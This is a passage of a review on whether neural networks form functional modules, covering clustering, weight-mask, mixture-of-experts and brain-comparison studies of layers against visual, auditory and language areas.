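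Training usually lowered the score, but a few large weights could do that without meaningful organisation. Filan and colleagues therefore also clustered copies of the networks with the weights shuffled within each layer. Six large networks trained on ImageNet were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 typically passed this test only if training included both dropout, which silences random units at each step, and pruning, which deletes most of the weights.

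In one task, very close to the digit-sum example, the network received two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum. In a second task, used for comparison, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. Relative to their shuffled versions, the networks trained on sums were more clustered than those trained to name the digit, as we would expect if they process the two halves separately. However, their n-cut was no lower before this adjustment, and clustering does not show that the clusters correspond to the two digits.

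In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters have functions. They removed the part of a cluster in one layer and compared the damage with that from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Unusually many clusters were more important than random groups, but the typical cluster often was not. Removing a cluster reduced accuracy roughly one and a half times as much as removing a random group in a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, but only about half as much in a similar network trained on CIFAR-10.

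The damage was rarely concentrated on particular classes. This is compatible with clusters handling sub-tasks, because a detector for fur or wheels would serve many classes. A single artificial image could often activate a whole cluster more strongly than it could a random group, which suggests that the units in a cluster respond to related features. This result is almost guaranteed for clusters formed from units with correlated activity, but clusters based only on weights also passed the test in the ImageNet networks. The method does not identify what any cluster does.

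### Weight masks for single functions

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, chose a function and searched for the weights that perform it. They argue that the weights do the computing, while units can act as wires that carry signals for several functions. After training a network, they froze its weights and trained a mask to keep or remove each one, so that the remaining weights would perform the chosen function. A penalty favoured removing weights. The mask could not rescale weights, since that might have changed what the network computes.

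In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result, with an extra input selecting the operation. The weights used for the two operations overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the first and last layers. The overlap was limited partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used every addition weight, the two would have shared only 26% of all the weights in use. The networks' errors are more informative than the overlap. When a feedforward network had only its addition weights and was told to multiply, it tended to add.

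The networks did not reuse modules, however. In a second experiment, they had to calculate both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They learned addition separately for each pair, although one adder could have served both, especially in the feedforward network, which received only one pair at a time. Removing that network's weights for the first pair reduced accuracy on that pair from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair only fell to 94%. In a recurrent network, the figures were 2% and 100%.

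Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing is hard to learn because the weights that carry numbers to a common adder also change how they are encoded. The two-hop transformer that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained had a similar problem across its layers, because the upper layers could not use facts that only the lower layers had learned.

The researchers also used the masks to find weights that a single class depends on. When they trained a mask on CIFAR-10 photographs that excluded one class, such as airplanes, accuracy dropped sharply on that class but barely changed on the others. This need not contradict Hod and colleagues, because the weights that only one class needs may be scattered over the network instead of forming a cluster, and removing whole units also removes weights that several classes share.

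Csordás and colleagues also tested networks on commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to translate into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained the networks on the full range of commands, then trained masks on only some of them. These masks removed weights that the other commands needed, even though the same rules apply to both sets. This is evidence against a general module for "twice", but they did not search for such a module directly.

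### A direct test of separable subroutines

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) searched for modules that each solve one part of a task. Their networks received four images and had to find the odd one out. In one version, the three matching images each contained two shapes, with one inside the other and touching it. The odd image broke this rule. A network could check the two conditions separately and combine the results, or learn a single template for "inside and touching".

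To tell these apart, the researchers trained a mask to isolate a subnetwork for one condition, such as "inside". They then tested the subnetwork and the rest of the network separately. In some test cases, the odd image broke only the inside condition, because its shapes touched side by side. In others, it broke only the contact condition, because one shape was inside the other without touching it. If the network checks the conditions separately, the subnetwork should solve the first kind and have chance accuracy (25%) on the second, and the rest of the network should do the reverse. If the network uses one template, each part should do equally well on both kinds.

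Other versions combined each of these conditions with the number of shapes. In the language versions, the network had to pick the odd one out of four sentences. In "the customers in front of the dancers is old", for example, the verb is singular, as the rule requires, but the subject is plural. Another rule concerned pronouns such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to. The researchers trained three copies each of ResNet50 and a wider version of it on every image rule, and three copies of a four-layer BERT on every language rule. They excluded image transformers, which never reached 90% accuracy. They kept one ResNet50 that reached only 75.9% on the inside-and-contact rule. All the other networks they analyzed scored above 99%.

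In all 16 combinations of network type, rule and condition, the isolated subnetwork did better on its own condition than on the other. This is weaker evidence for separate modules than it seems, because Lepori and colleagues could also find such subnetworks in untrained networks. Selecting from millions of random weights with a mask can produce a function the network never learned.

Removing the subnetwork is a better test because it shows what the remaining weights can do. In untrained ResNet50 networks, removal reduced performance on both conditions to guessing. In trained networks, it harmed the target condition significantly more than the other in 8 of the 16 combinations. The results for ResNet50 and BERT were as follows:

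| Network | Rule | Condition removed | Significantly more harm to that condition? | Significantly different from untrained networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Inside and contact | Inside | No | No |
| ResNet50 | Inside and contact | Contact | No | No |
| ResNet50 | Inside and number | Inside | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet50 | Inside and number | Number | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet50 | Contact and number | Contact | Yes | Yes |
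| ResNet50 | Contact and number | Number | No | No |
| BERT | Subject and verb | Subject | Yes | Yes |
| BERT | Subject and verb | Verb | No | Yes |
| BERT | Pronoun and noun | Pronoun | Yes | Yes |
| BERT | Pronoun and noun | Noun | Yes | Yes |

These networks often split a task into the sub-tasks a person would name, although their training rewarded only the combined answer. The split was incomplete and depended on the rule. BERT models pretrained on general text had separate modules more consistently, but pretraining made no clear difference to the image networks.

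Some details weaken the result. The researchers tried up to 24 settings for each mask and kept the mask whose removal separated the two conditions most clearly in validation data. They reused those settings for the untrained networks instead of searching again, which gave the trained networks an advantage. The modules are also not always small. In two of the three contact-and-number networks, the contact mask kept 31% to 42% of the weights available to it and the number mask kept at most 2.5%, although Lepori and colleagues describe the contact module as small and the number function as more diffuse.

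For one ResNet50, they also measured overlap between masks by dividing the number of weights that all the masks keep by the number that at least one keeps. Three masks for "inside" scored above 0.95 in every layer, while masks for "inside" and "number" scored between 0.03 and 0.32. The low overlap between "inside" and "number" is not strong evidence of separation, since two random masks that each keep 20% of the weights would score only 0.11. The much higher overlap among the "inside" masks does show that the search for that module finds nearly the same weights each time.

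These experiments support the view that a layer can contain modules for several sub-tasks. In the networks that learned the "inside" and "number" conditions, the best masks for both covered only the last one or two of ResNet50's four stages, so the two modules were in much the same layers. But neither condition depends on the other, and the networks could check them in parallel, so finding separate modules is not evidence that the network works through its sub-tasks in sequence.

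### Networks trained on two tasks

Networks that learn two tasks at once have a clearer reason to develop modules. Scholte, Losch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, trained two copies of AlexNet on the same photographs, which each had a short text label printed over them. Both copies had to name the object from 234 narrow classes. One also had to name the object's broader category, and the other had to identify the printed label. The researchers then estimated how much each unit contributed to each task by averaging out its activation and measuring how the predictions changed.

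In the network with related tasks, most units in layers 2 to 5 contributed to both. The unrelated tasks shared units less, and sharing decreased towards the higher layers. The first layer was an exception, with less sharing than expected, perhaps because reading text requires little more than detecting horizontal and vertical lines at that stage. The second task also affected accuracy slightly, with the correct narrow class missing from the top five guesses for 14.0% of images when the tasks were related and 15.2% when they were not.

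The comparison is somewhat extreme, because an object's narrow class already determines its broad category. A network that recognises a breed of dog needs to compute little more to recognise a dog, so the two tasks will almost inevitably share parts of the network. Tasks that are related but do not determine each other would test the idea better.

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. A network trained on both learned to separate them without any built-in division. Removing the filters that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees.

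In both studies, the researchers chose the two tasks and gave the network labels for each, so the results show that networks can form separate modules for whole tasks, especially when the tasks need different features. Lepori and colleagues' result is more relevant to sub-tasks, because their networks never received separate labels for the two conditions during their original training.

### Experts and modules in language models

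Many recent language models have modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller blocks, called experts, replace the usual feed-forward block, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The designers do not decide what each expert should do. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that studies disagree about what experts learn. Some found experts for broad subjects such as biology or coding, while others found experts that respond to particular tokens or grammatical features. The paper's own comparison suggests that experts come closer to having a single meaning each as the router selects a smaller fraction of them.

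*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, so the categories don't have to be chosen in advance. It then calculates how much of each feature comes from each expert. About half of an expert's main features belong to that expert alone, and most pairs of experts share almost none. The experts fall into broad areas of very different sizes, including computing, mathematics and text formatting, and divide each area into narrower subfields.

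*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), by contrast, finds that experts do not divide clearly by subject. Units that specialise in a subject are concentrated in a few experts, but many of those experts serve several subjects. The two findings are compatible, because an expert can have features of its own while a subject such as mathematics draws on many experts. The paper also reports that the importance of units within experts changes during pretraining while measurements of whole experts stay stable, so experts may be too coarse a unit for studying specialisation.

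Ordinary language models seem to have similar groupings. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides units into 10, 15 or 20 modules without labels, then has a language model summarise the texts that activate each module most. All the modules received recognisable descriptions. The one for information retrieval relied on lower layers, while those for mathematics and code also involved deeper ones. But the researchers set the number of modules, so the method cannot show how many a model has. When they raised the number from 10 to 20, one large module for algorithmic programming split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code.

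People would recognise most of these modules as topics or skills, but not as sub-tasks. "Mathematics" describes a kind of text, whereas a sub-task is a step whose result a later step uses, such as carrying a digit. Dividing a network by topic can also give different parts from dividing it by step. Recalling a fact about a protein and recalling one about a city may involve the same steps, such as enriching the subject's representation and then extracting an attribute, but different experts.

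## Comparing network layers with brain areas

The idea that a network's layers work as stages in a pipeline began with the visual cortex. Researchers can compare the two by showing the same pictures to a network and to a person or animal, then measuring which layer's activity resembles that of which brain area. If early layers match early areas and late layers match late ones, the brain and the network may divide up the work of recognition in a similar way. But the same recordings can support different conclusions, depending on how researchers define a match.

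### Two ways to measure a match

An encoding model predicts brain activity from the activations of one layer. For a single neuron, or a single voxel (a small block of tissue in an fMRI scan), it computes

predicted response = b + Σ w_i · h_i

where h_i is the activation of unit i. Researchers fit the weights w_i and the constant b on some of the pictures and test the predictions on the rest. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured responses, and the layer with the highest score is the best match.

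Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network layer with a brain area without fitting any weights. It calculates how much the layer's activations differ for every pair of pictures, does the same for the brain area's responses, and correlates the two tables of differences. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers of a network in much the same way.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a layer has two units, and a brain area has one neuron:

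| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, left | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cup, right | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Ball, left | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Ball, right | 1 | 3 | 20 |

The first three pictures are enough to fit an encoding model, which gives unit 1 a weight of 10, unit 2 a weight of 0 and b a value of 10. The model correctly predicts a response of 20 to the fourth picture, so the match is perfect. RSA instead compares the distances between pictures in the neuron's responses with those in the layer. The neuron's responses differ by 0 when two pictures show the same object and by 10 otherwise, but in the layer the two cups are 3 apart, while the cup and ball on the left are only 1 apart. Over all six pairs, the correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.44.

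The encoding model ignores unit 2, but RSA counts everything the layer represents. A good encoding score therefore shows that a layer contains features that predict an area's responses, but the layer may also contain many features that the area lacks.

### Early layers and early visual areas

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, compared many image networks with recordings from the visual cortex. The better a network categorised objects, the better it predicted the responses of individual sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). They then found a network that performed as well as people on a range of recognition tasks. Although they had not trained it on brain data, its top layer predicted responses in IT well and its intermediate layers predicted responses in V4.

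*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that another network's fit to V4 peaked at the third pooling layer, with a correlation of 0.95 after correction for noise in the recordings. Its fit to IT peaked later, in the fifth convolutional block, at 0.88.

Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, used RSA to look for the same order in people, and for a similar order in time. They showed 118 photographs to 15 people and to an eight-layer network trained on 683 kinds of object. In the fMRI data, the lower layers matched areas at the back of the brain, where visual processing in the cortex begins. The higher layers matched areas further forward, including parts of the dorsal stream, a second chain of visual areas that runs to the parietal cortex and which researchers usually associate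 with location and action.

To measure timing, they used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields every millisecond. They found the moment at which each layer best matched the brain, and correlated it with the layer's number. They repeated this for networks with different training:

| Training | Correlation between layer number and time of best match |
|---|---|
| Objects | 0.35 |
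| Scenes | 0.44 |
| Photographs with random labels | −0.01 |
| Noise images | −0.04 |
| None | −0.60 |

The architecture alone produces some resemblance to the brain. The untrained network even matched V1 better than the trained one did. But deeper layers matched later activity only after training on meaningful categories. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* similarly reports that V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1. However, both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained on a few tasks, such as finding edges or solving jigsaws.

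The order in time was far from perfect even in the object network. The relationship was weak and negative among its first four layers, so the overall correlation depends on the last four. This supports a rough division into earlier and later processing more than a match between eight layers and eight successive steps in the brain.

### Two routes through the visual cortex

A network with a single chain of layers can only order brain areas along a line. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026) looked for a more complex arrangement. They used fMRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed thousands of photographs. They divided each half of the cortex into 180 regions and used RSA to compare regions across people and with the layers of 31 vision and language models.

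Three groups of regions organised the pictures most consistently across people, and each matched the vision models differently:

- Early visual cortex matched the shallowest layers best.
- A ventral group, near the underside of the brain, matched layers over a broad range of depths. It arranged pictures from wide scenes to close views of objects.
- A lateral group, on the side of the brain, matched the deepest layers best. It mainly separated pictures with people or animals from those without.

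Regions with similar organisation formed two routes from early visual cortex, one to the ventral group and one to the lateral group. This differs from the traditional division into a ventral "what" stream and a dorsal "where" stream, although still photographs may not engage the dorsal stream much.

The direction of the routes is less certain than their existence. The researchers drew each arrow from the region that matched a shallower layer to the region that matched a deeper one. Because this order comes from the networks, it is not evidence that the brain processes pictures in the same order. The researchers also state that the arrows do not imply causation.

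The routes also depend on the pictures. The researchers found both routes again, though less clearly, in four people who viewed similar scenes in another study, but not in three people who viewed isolated objects. When they removed the main dimension that people shared in each group of brain areas, agreement between people fell by 30% in the lateral group, 8% in early visual cortex and 4% in the ventral group. The lateral route may therefore be prominent largely because 65% of the original scenes contained people or animals.

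The language models received captions instead of pictures and matched mainly the lateral group. This match was already present at the first layer and soon levelled off. The first layer's match almost completely predicted the level a model reached (r = 0.97). Most of the match therefore probably comes from which things the caption mentions rather than from how later layers combine the words.

### Driving a network with brain activity

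Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, argue that all such comparisons are too lenient because they measure how much variation a layer shares with a brain area, and much of that variation may be irrelevant to recognising the object. If a layer and an area play the same role, the network should still reach the right answer when brain activity replaces the layer's activations. This test is similar to activation patching, except that the inserted activations come from a brain.

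Sexton and Love used VGG-16. For each brain area and layer l, they fitted a linear map W that converts brain activity r into the activations that the same picture produces in the network:

W · r ≈ h(l)

Then, for each picture they had held back, they inserted W · r at layer l instead of giving the network the picture, and let the remaining layers compute an answer.

They applied this to two fMRI studies of people and one set of recordings from V4 and IT in two monkeys. For the fMRI data, they measured how often the network gave a class a higher probability for a picture of that class than for a picture of another class. The pictures shown to the monkeys did not fit the network's labels, so for the recordings they measured how closely the output probabilities matched those the network produced from the picture itself.

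Activity from every area Sexton and Love tested along the ventral stream worked best in the late layers, including V1 in people and V4 in monkeys. If early areas corresponded to early layers, V1 activity should have worked best in an early layer. When they applied an ordinary encoding analysis to the monkey data, they found the usual match between V4 and earlier layers and between IT and later ones. The two results therefore differ because of the test, not the recordings.

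Standard classifiers that read the class directly from the fMRI data did no better than guessing. One of the two studies had only two pictures per class to learn from. VGG-16 had already learned the classes from about a million photographs, so the researchers only had to fit a translation from the fMRI data into its activations. It even worked for classes they had left out when fitting it.

### Signs of feedback from IT to V4

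Sexton and Love concluded that all these areas contain information about object categories, even if most of their activity reflects simpler properties. They proposed that this information first arises in IT and then travels back to earlier areas. For example, V4 would at first respond to a picture's simple features and only later carry information about its category.

They tested this on the monkey recordings, in which each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 100-millisecond gap. They divided the recordings into 10-millisecond steps and used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. For an effect of IT on V4, the model is

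V4(t) = Σ a_k · V4(t−k) + Σ b_k · IT(t−k)

where k counts steps back in time. If the terms with b_k improve the prediction, IT "Granger-causes" V4. The researchers ran the analysis once with firing rates and once with a measure of how well each area's activity could drive the network.

Firing rates in V4 initially predicted those in IT, as expected if signals from the eye reach V4 first. When the analysis instead used each area's ability to drive the network, IT initially predicted V4. In both analyses, each area later predicted the other. This fits the idea that category information flows back from IT.

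Granger causality does not prove such a flow, however. If both areas carry the same slowly changing category signal but the IT recordings contain less noise, past IT activity would help predict V4 activity even if nothing travelled between them. Silencing IT and checking whether V4 loses its category information would be a more direct test. The monkey data also contain no recordings from V1, and the evidence for V1 comes from fMRI, which is too slow to separate the first response to a picture from later feedback.

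### Objections to the late-layer result

Sexton and Love consider several ways their method might favour late layers. One is that brain recordings might be too coarse to reproduce the detail in an early layer. They reply that a claim of correspondence needs data good enough to support it, and that a single noisy neuron, for example, could not stand in for a whole layer. They add that each unit in the network gets its own regression from the brain data, so layer size should not matter much.

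Another objection is that an error introduced early could grow as it passes through more layers. To test this, the researchers added random noise to the activations at different layers. The noise did the most damage to the last convolutional layer when they added it just before that layer, and less when they added it earlier. Later layers therefore seem to remove noise rather than amplify it.

They also used the pictures' pixels in place of brain activity. The earliest layers matched the pixels best, which shows that the method can detect a match with an early layer when the data are good enough.

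These replies deal well with the claim that the method can never favour early layers, but they are less convincing as evidence that V1 does not resemble an early layer. An fMRI voxel averages over very many neurons, so it may lose the fine detail that an early layer needs but keep the coarser information that is enough for a late one. The errors of a linear map are also systematic rather than random, and they may blur a whole picture in a way that later layers might not be able to correct.

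V1 could also drive late layers without containing any feedback about categories. Many categories have typical colours, textures and layouts, so a map could partly predict a late layer's activations from simple features. The result shows that activity in early areas can support recognition when fed into a trained network, but not that the brain uses the activity in this way.

### Training networks on brain responses

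St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, questioned the usual conclusion from the other direction. They asked whether a model has to be hierarchical to predict the visual cortex well. They distinguished three meanings of the word:

- In a compositional hierarchy, later areas need more non-linear steps than earlier ones.
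- In an entailment hierarchy, later areas build on the features of earlier ones.
- In an integration hierarchy, later areas combine information from larger parts of the picture.

They trained two kinds of network to predict the responses of areas V1 to V4 in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The joint network used one chain of layers to predict all four areas. The other had four separate branches, each trained on one area. In both, the model for each voxel could use the output of every layer in its network or branch, so either design could have developed all three hierarchies.

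The two designs predicted brain activity almost equally well. In V4, the design with separate branches did slightly better, predicting activity more accurately in 68% of voxels. Both developed the integration hierarchy, in which voxels in later areas use information from larger parts of the picture.

Only the joint network developed the other two. In that network, the share of the prediction that depended on the lower half of the layers fell from about 60% for V1 to 30% for V4. In the separate branches, this share was about 75% for V1 to V3 and over 90% for V4. The branch for V4 therefore did not need more processing steps than the branch for V1.

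St-Yves and colleagues tested for entailment by freezing the features learned for one area and training a new readout to predict another. If V4 builds on V1, features learned for V4 should also predict V1, but features learned for V1 should fail to predict V4. They summarised the results in an index that is 1 for strict entailment and 0 for none. AlexNet scored 1.0 and the joint network 0.9, but the separate branches scored only 0.3. When they applied the test to the brain responses themselves, the index was 0.0, though noise makes that result hard to interpret.

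The V4 branch predicted V4 well without developing features built on those of V1, so a good prediction of V4 does not require such features. A good match with a hierarchical network is therefore weak evidence that the brain needs that hierarchy, although researchers had often reasoned that hierarchical networks predict the visual cortex well because the cortex is hierarchical in the same way.

St-Yves and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent match between the order of layers and the order of brain areas comes from using a network with a single chain of layers. Units in deeper layers receive larger parts of the picture, and so do neurons in later brain areas, so a single-chain network will tend to match later areas with deeper layers. This can't be the whole explanation, because deeper units in an untrained network also receive larger parts of the picture, yet Cichy and colleagues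 found no such order without training.

The result doesn't show that the cortex works as four independent branches. Removing the model's V1 branch would leave the other three unaffected, whereas inactivating V1 in a real brain greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4. The networks also explained only 37% to 78% of the variation that a model could in principle predict, depending on the person and area, so a more accurate model might still need a hierarchy.

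### From a match to a function

A brain area's function depends on what it computes from its inputs and on how other areas use the result. A correlation with a network layer gives only indirect information about either. It shows that the area's responses vary with the layer's features over a particular set of pictures, which can suggest what the area represents and which experiments to try next.

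A neuron and a unit in a network can have correlated responses even when they respond to different features, because features often occur together. Suppose the neuron responds to grass and the unit responds to animals. Of 100 photographs, 50 show animals, and 45 of these also show grass. Of the other 50, only five show grass. The correlation between the neuron and the unit is then 0.8. Photographs of animals on sand and of empty lawns would reveal the difference.

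The tests of necessity and use require changing activity in the brain area itself, as in the experiments that inactivated V1. Sexton and Love's method comes closer to such a test than ordinary correlation does, but they changed only the network. Their experiment shows what VGG-16 can do with activity from V4, but the brain areas that receive signals from V4 may use it differently.

### Audio networks and the auditory cortex

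The match between depth and brain area also appears in hearing. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 trained audio networks with fMRI recordings of 28 people listening to 165 short natural sounds. Fifteen of the networks predicted responses in the auditory cortex better than a standard model built from fixed sound filters.

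In nearly all of these fifteen, middle stages best predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex, where sound first reaches the cortex, and deeper stages best predicted activity in the areas around it. RSA gave the same general result. When the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each stage, the pattern disappeared, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

The evidence supports two levels better than a long sequence of them. Tuckute and colleagues found no clear differences in depth between the three regions outside the primary auditory cortex. The two methods also often gave different stages for the same region, and the results of one explained only 21% of the variation in the results of the other. Reports that an area matches a particular layer may therefore be more precise than the methods can support.

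The networks trained to recognise speech in background noise matched brain responses better than those trained on clean speech. Networks trained on speech tasks were generally best at predicting speech-selective responses, while those trained on a wide range of sounds were best at predicting responses selective for music and pitch. A network can therefore match one part of an area's activity well and another part poorly.

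*Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* reports a similar order in networks trained on speech. Their layers correlated with activity from the auditory nerve to the cortex, and deeper layers matched higher-order auditory areas better.

### Layer depth and the timing of language responses

When processing language, a single brain area may go through something like a network's sequence of layers over time. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers gave a transcript to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers. They used each layer's activations for a word to predict brain activity at every 25-millisecond step from two seconds before the word began to two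 seconds after.

The researchers noted when each layer's prediction was most accurate. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, deeper layers peaked later (r = 0.85). The correlation was similar in two areas of the temporal lobe, the anterior superior temporal gyrus (r = 0.92) and the temporal pole (r = 0.93). In the temporal pole, the first layer peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last about 400 milliseconds after. In the middle superior temporal gyrus, which is close to the early auditory cortex, the layers peaked in no clear order.

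These figures come from words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, but the researchers report that the pattern also held for words it did not predict and for Llama 2. *Author Correction* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2026) replaced incorrectly drawn plots in one figure, and the results did not change.

The high correlations overstate the evidence somewhat, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so the 48 layers are not 48 independent measurements. Simple mixing could also produce the ordering in time: if early layers mainly represent the previous word and late layers the current one, layers that blend the two would peak at intermediate times. Goldstein and colleagues tested this by replacing the middle layers with 10,000 sets of blends of the first and last layers. The real layers showed a stronger relationship between depth and time than the blends (p < 0.01), so simple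 mixing does not fully explain the ordering.

Intermediate layers consistently predicted brain activity better than the others, and layer 22 was best on average in the inferior frontal gyrus. So the result also doesn't mean that the best-matching layer changes from early to late as the brain processes a word. A late layer can peak later than a middle layer without ever being the better match. For example, a middle layer might score 0.20 at 100 milliseconds and 0.18 at 300, while a late layer scores 0.12 and then 0.14.

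It is also unclear what the successive steps would be. Goldstein and colleagues repeated the analysis with hand-built descriptions of each word's sounds, parts, grammar and meaning. These predicted brain activity less well than the language model did, and their peaks did not follow the expected order. Other descriptions might do better, but this result does not support the idea that the brain completes these four levels one after another. The researchers also cite evidence against a strict sequence of steps in language models.

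Some researchers suggest that a brain area such as the inferior frontal gyrus may work more like a recurrent network, reusing the same units over time, much as looped language models reuse their layers. If so, looking for one area per layer would miss steps that happen one after another in the same area.

### Why middle layers match the brain best

Studies of language and the brain commonly find that a model's middle layers match brain activity best, just as middle layers often give the most useful embeddings of a text. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies and concluded that they support this finding.

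An older explanation for why language models match the brain is that both learn to predict the next word. If good predictions caused the match, the last layer should match best, because it predicts the next word best. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a finding by Hosseini and colleagues that models trained on 100 million words matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further improvements in prediction did not improve the match.

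*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, by Emily Cheng and Richard Antonello, offers a different explanation. In their account, a model first builds abstract features and then predicts the next token, and the brain should best match the layers at the end of the first phase. They tested this with fMRI recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories. In OPT-1.3b, the match peaked at layer 17, where the tuned lens's predictions of the next token began to improve sharply. The layers that best matched the brain also tended to have the highest intrinsic dimension.

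*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) extended the comparison to six language models, three speech models and electrode recordings. In the language models, the layers that best fit the brain data lay 40% to 70% of the way through the network. Across all the models, a layer's intrinsic dimension correlated at 0.72 with its fit to the fMRI data and at 0.43 with its fit to the electrode data. Once the researchers accounted for intrinsic dimension, a layer's ability to predict the next token or sound explained almost none of the remaining differences in the fMRI fit. This ability had about a quarter as much effect on the electrode fit as intrinsic dimension did.

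High dimension alone does not produce a good match. Cheng and colleagues built random features of increasing dimension from the same words, and the features' correlation with fMRI activity levelled off at about 0.04. The best layers of trained models had a lower dimension but correlations above 0.1. The researchers therefore see the high dimension of these layers as a by-product of learning many useful features of language.

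They also trained one layer of a speech model on fMRI responses. As the layer got better at predicting brain activity, probes could decode more of the speech's meaning from it, and its intrinsic dimension rose. This is stronger evidence than the correlations across layers, because the researchers deliberately changed how well the layer predicted brain activity and the other two measurements changed as well. It still doesn't identify which features the model and the brain share.

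The explanation does not hold near the primary auditory cortex, where the match did not follow intrinsic dimension, probably because these regions respond more to the sound of speech than to its meaning. The results are also more informative about the second phase in language models than about any such phase in the brain. The match declines in late layers as the models prepare to output a token, but the people in the fMRI study only listened, so they had no reason to prepare a next word of their own.
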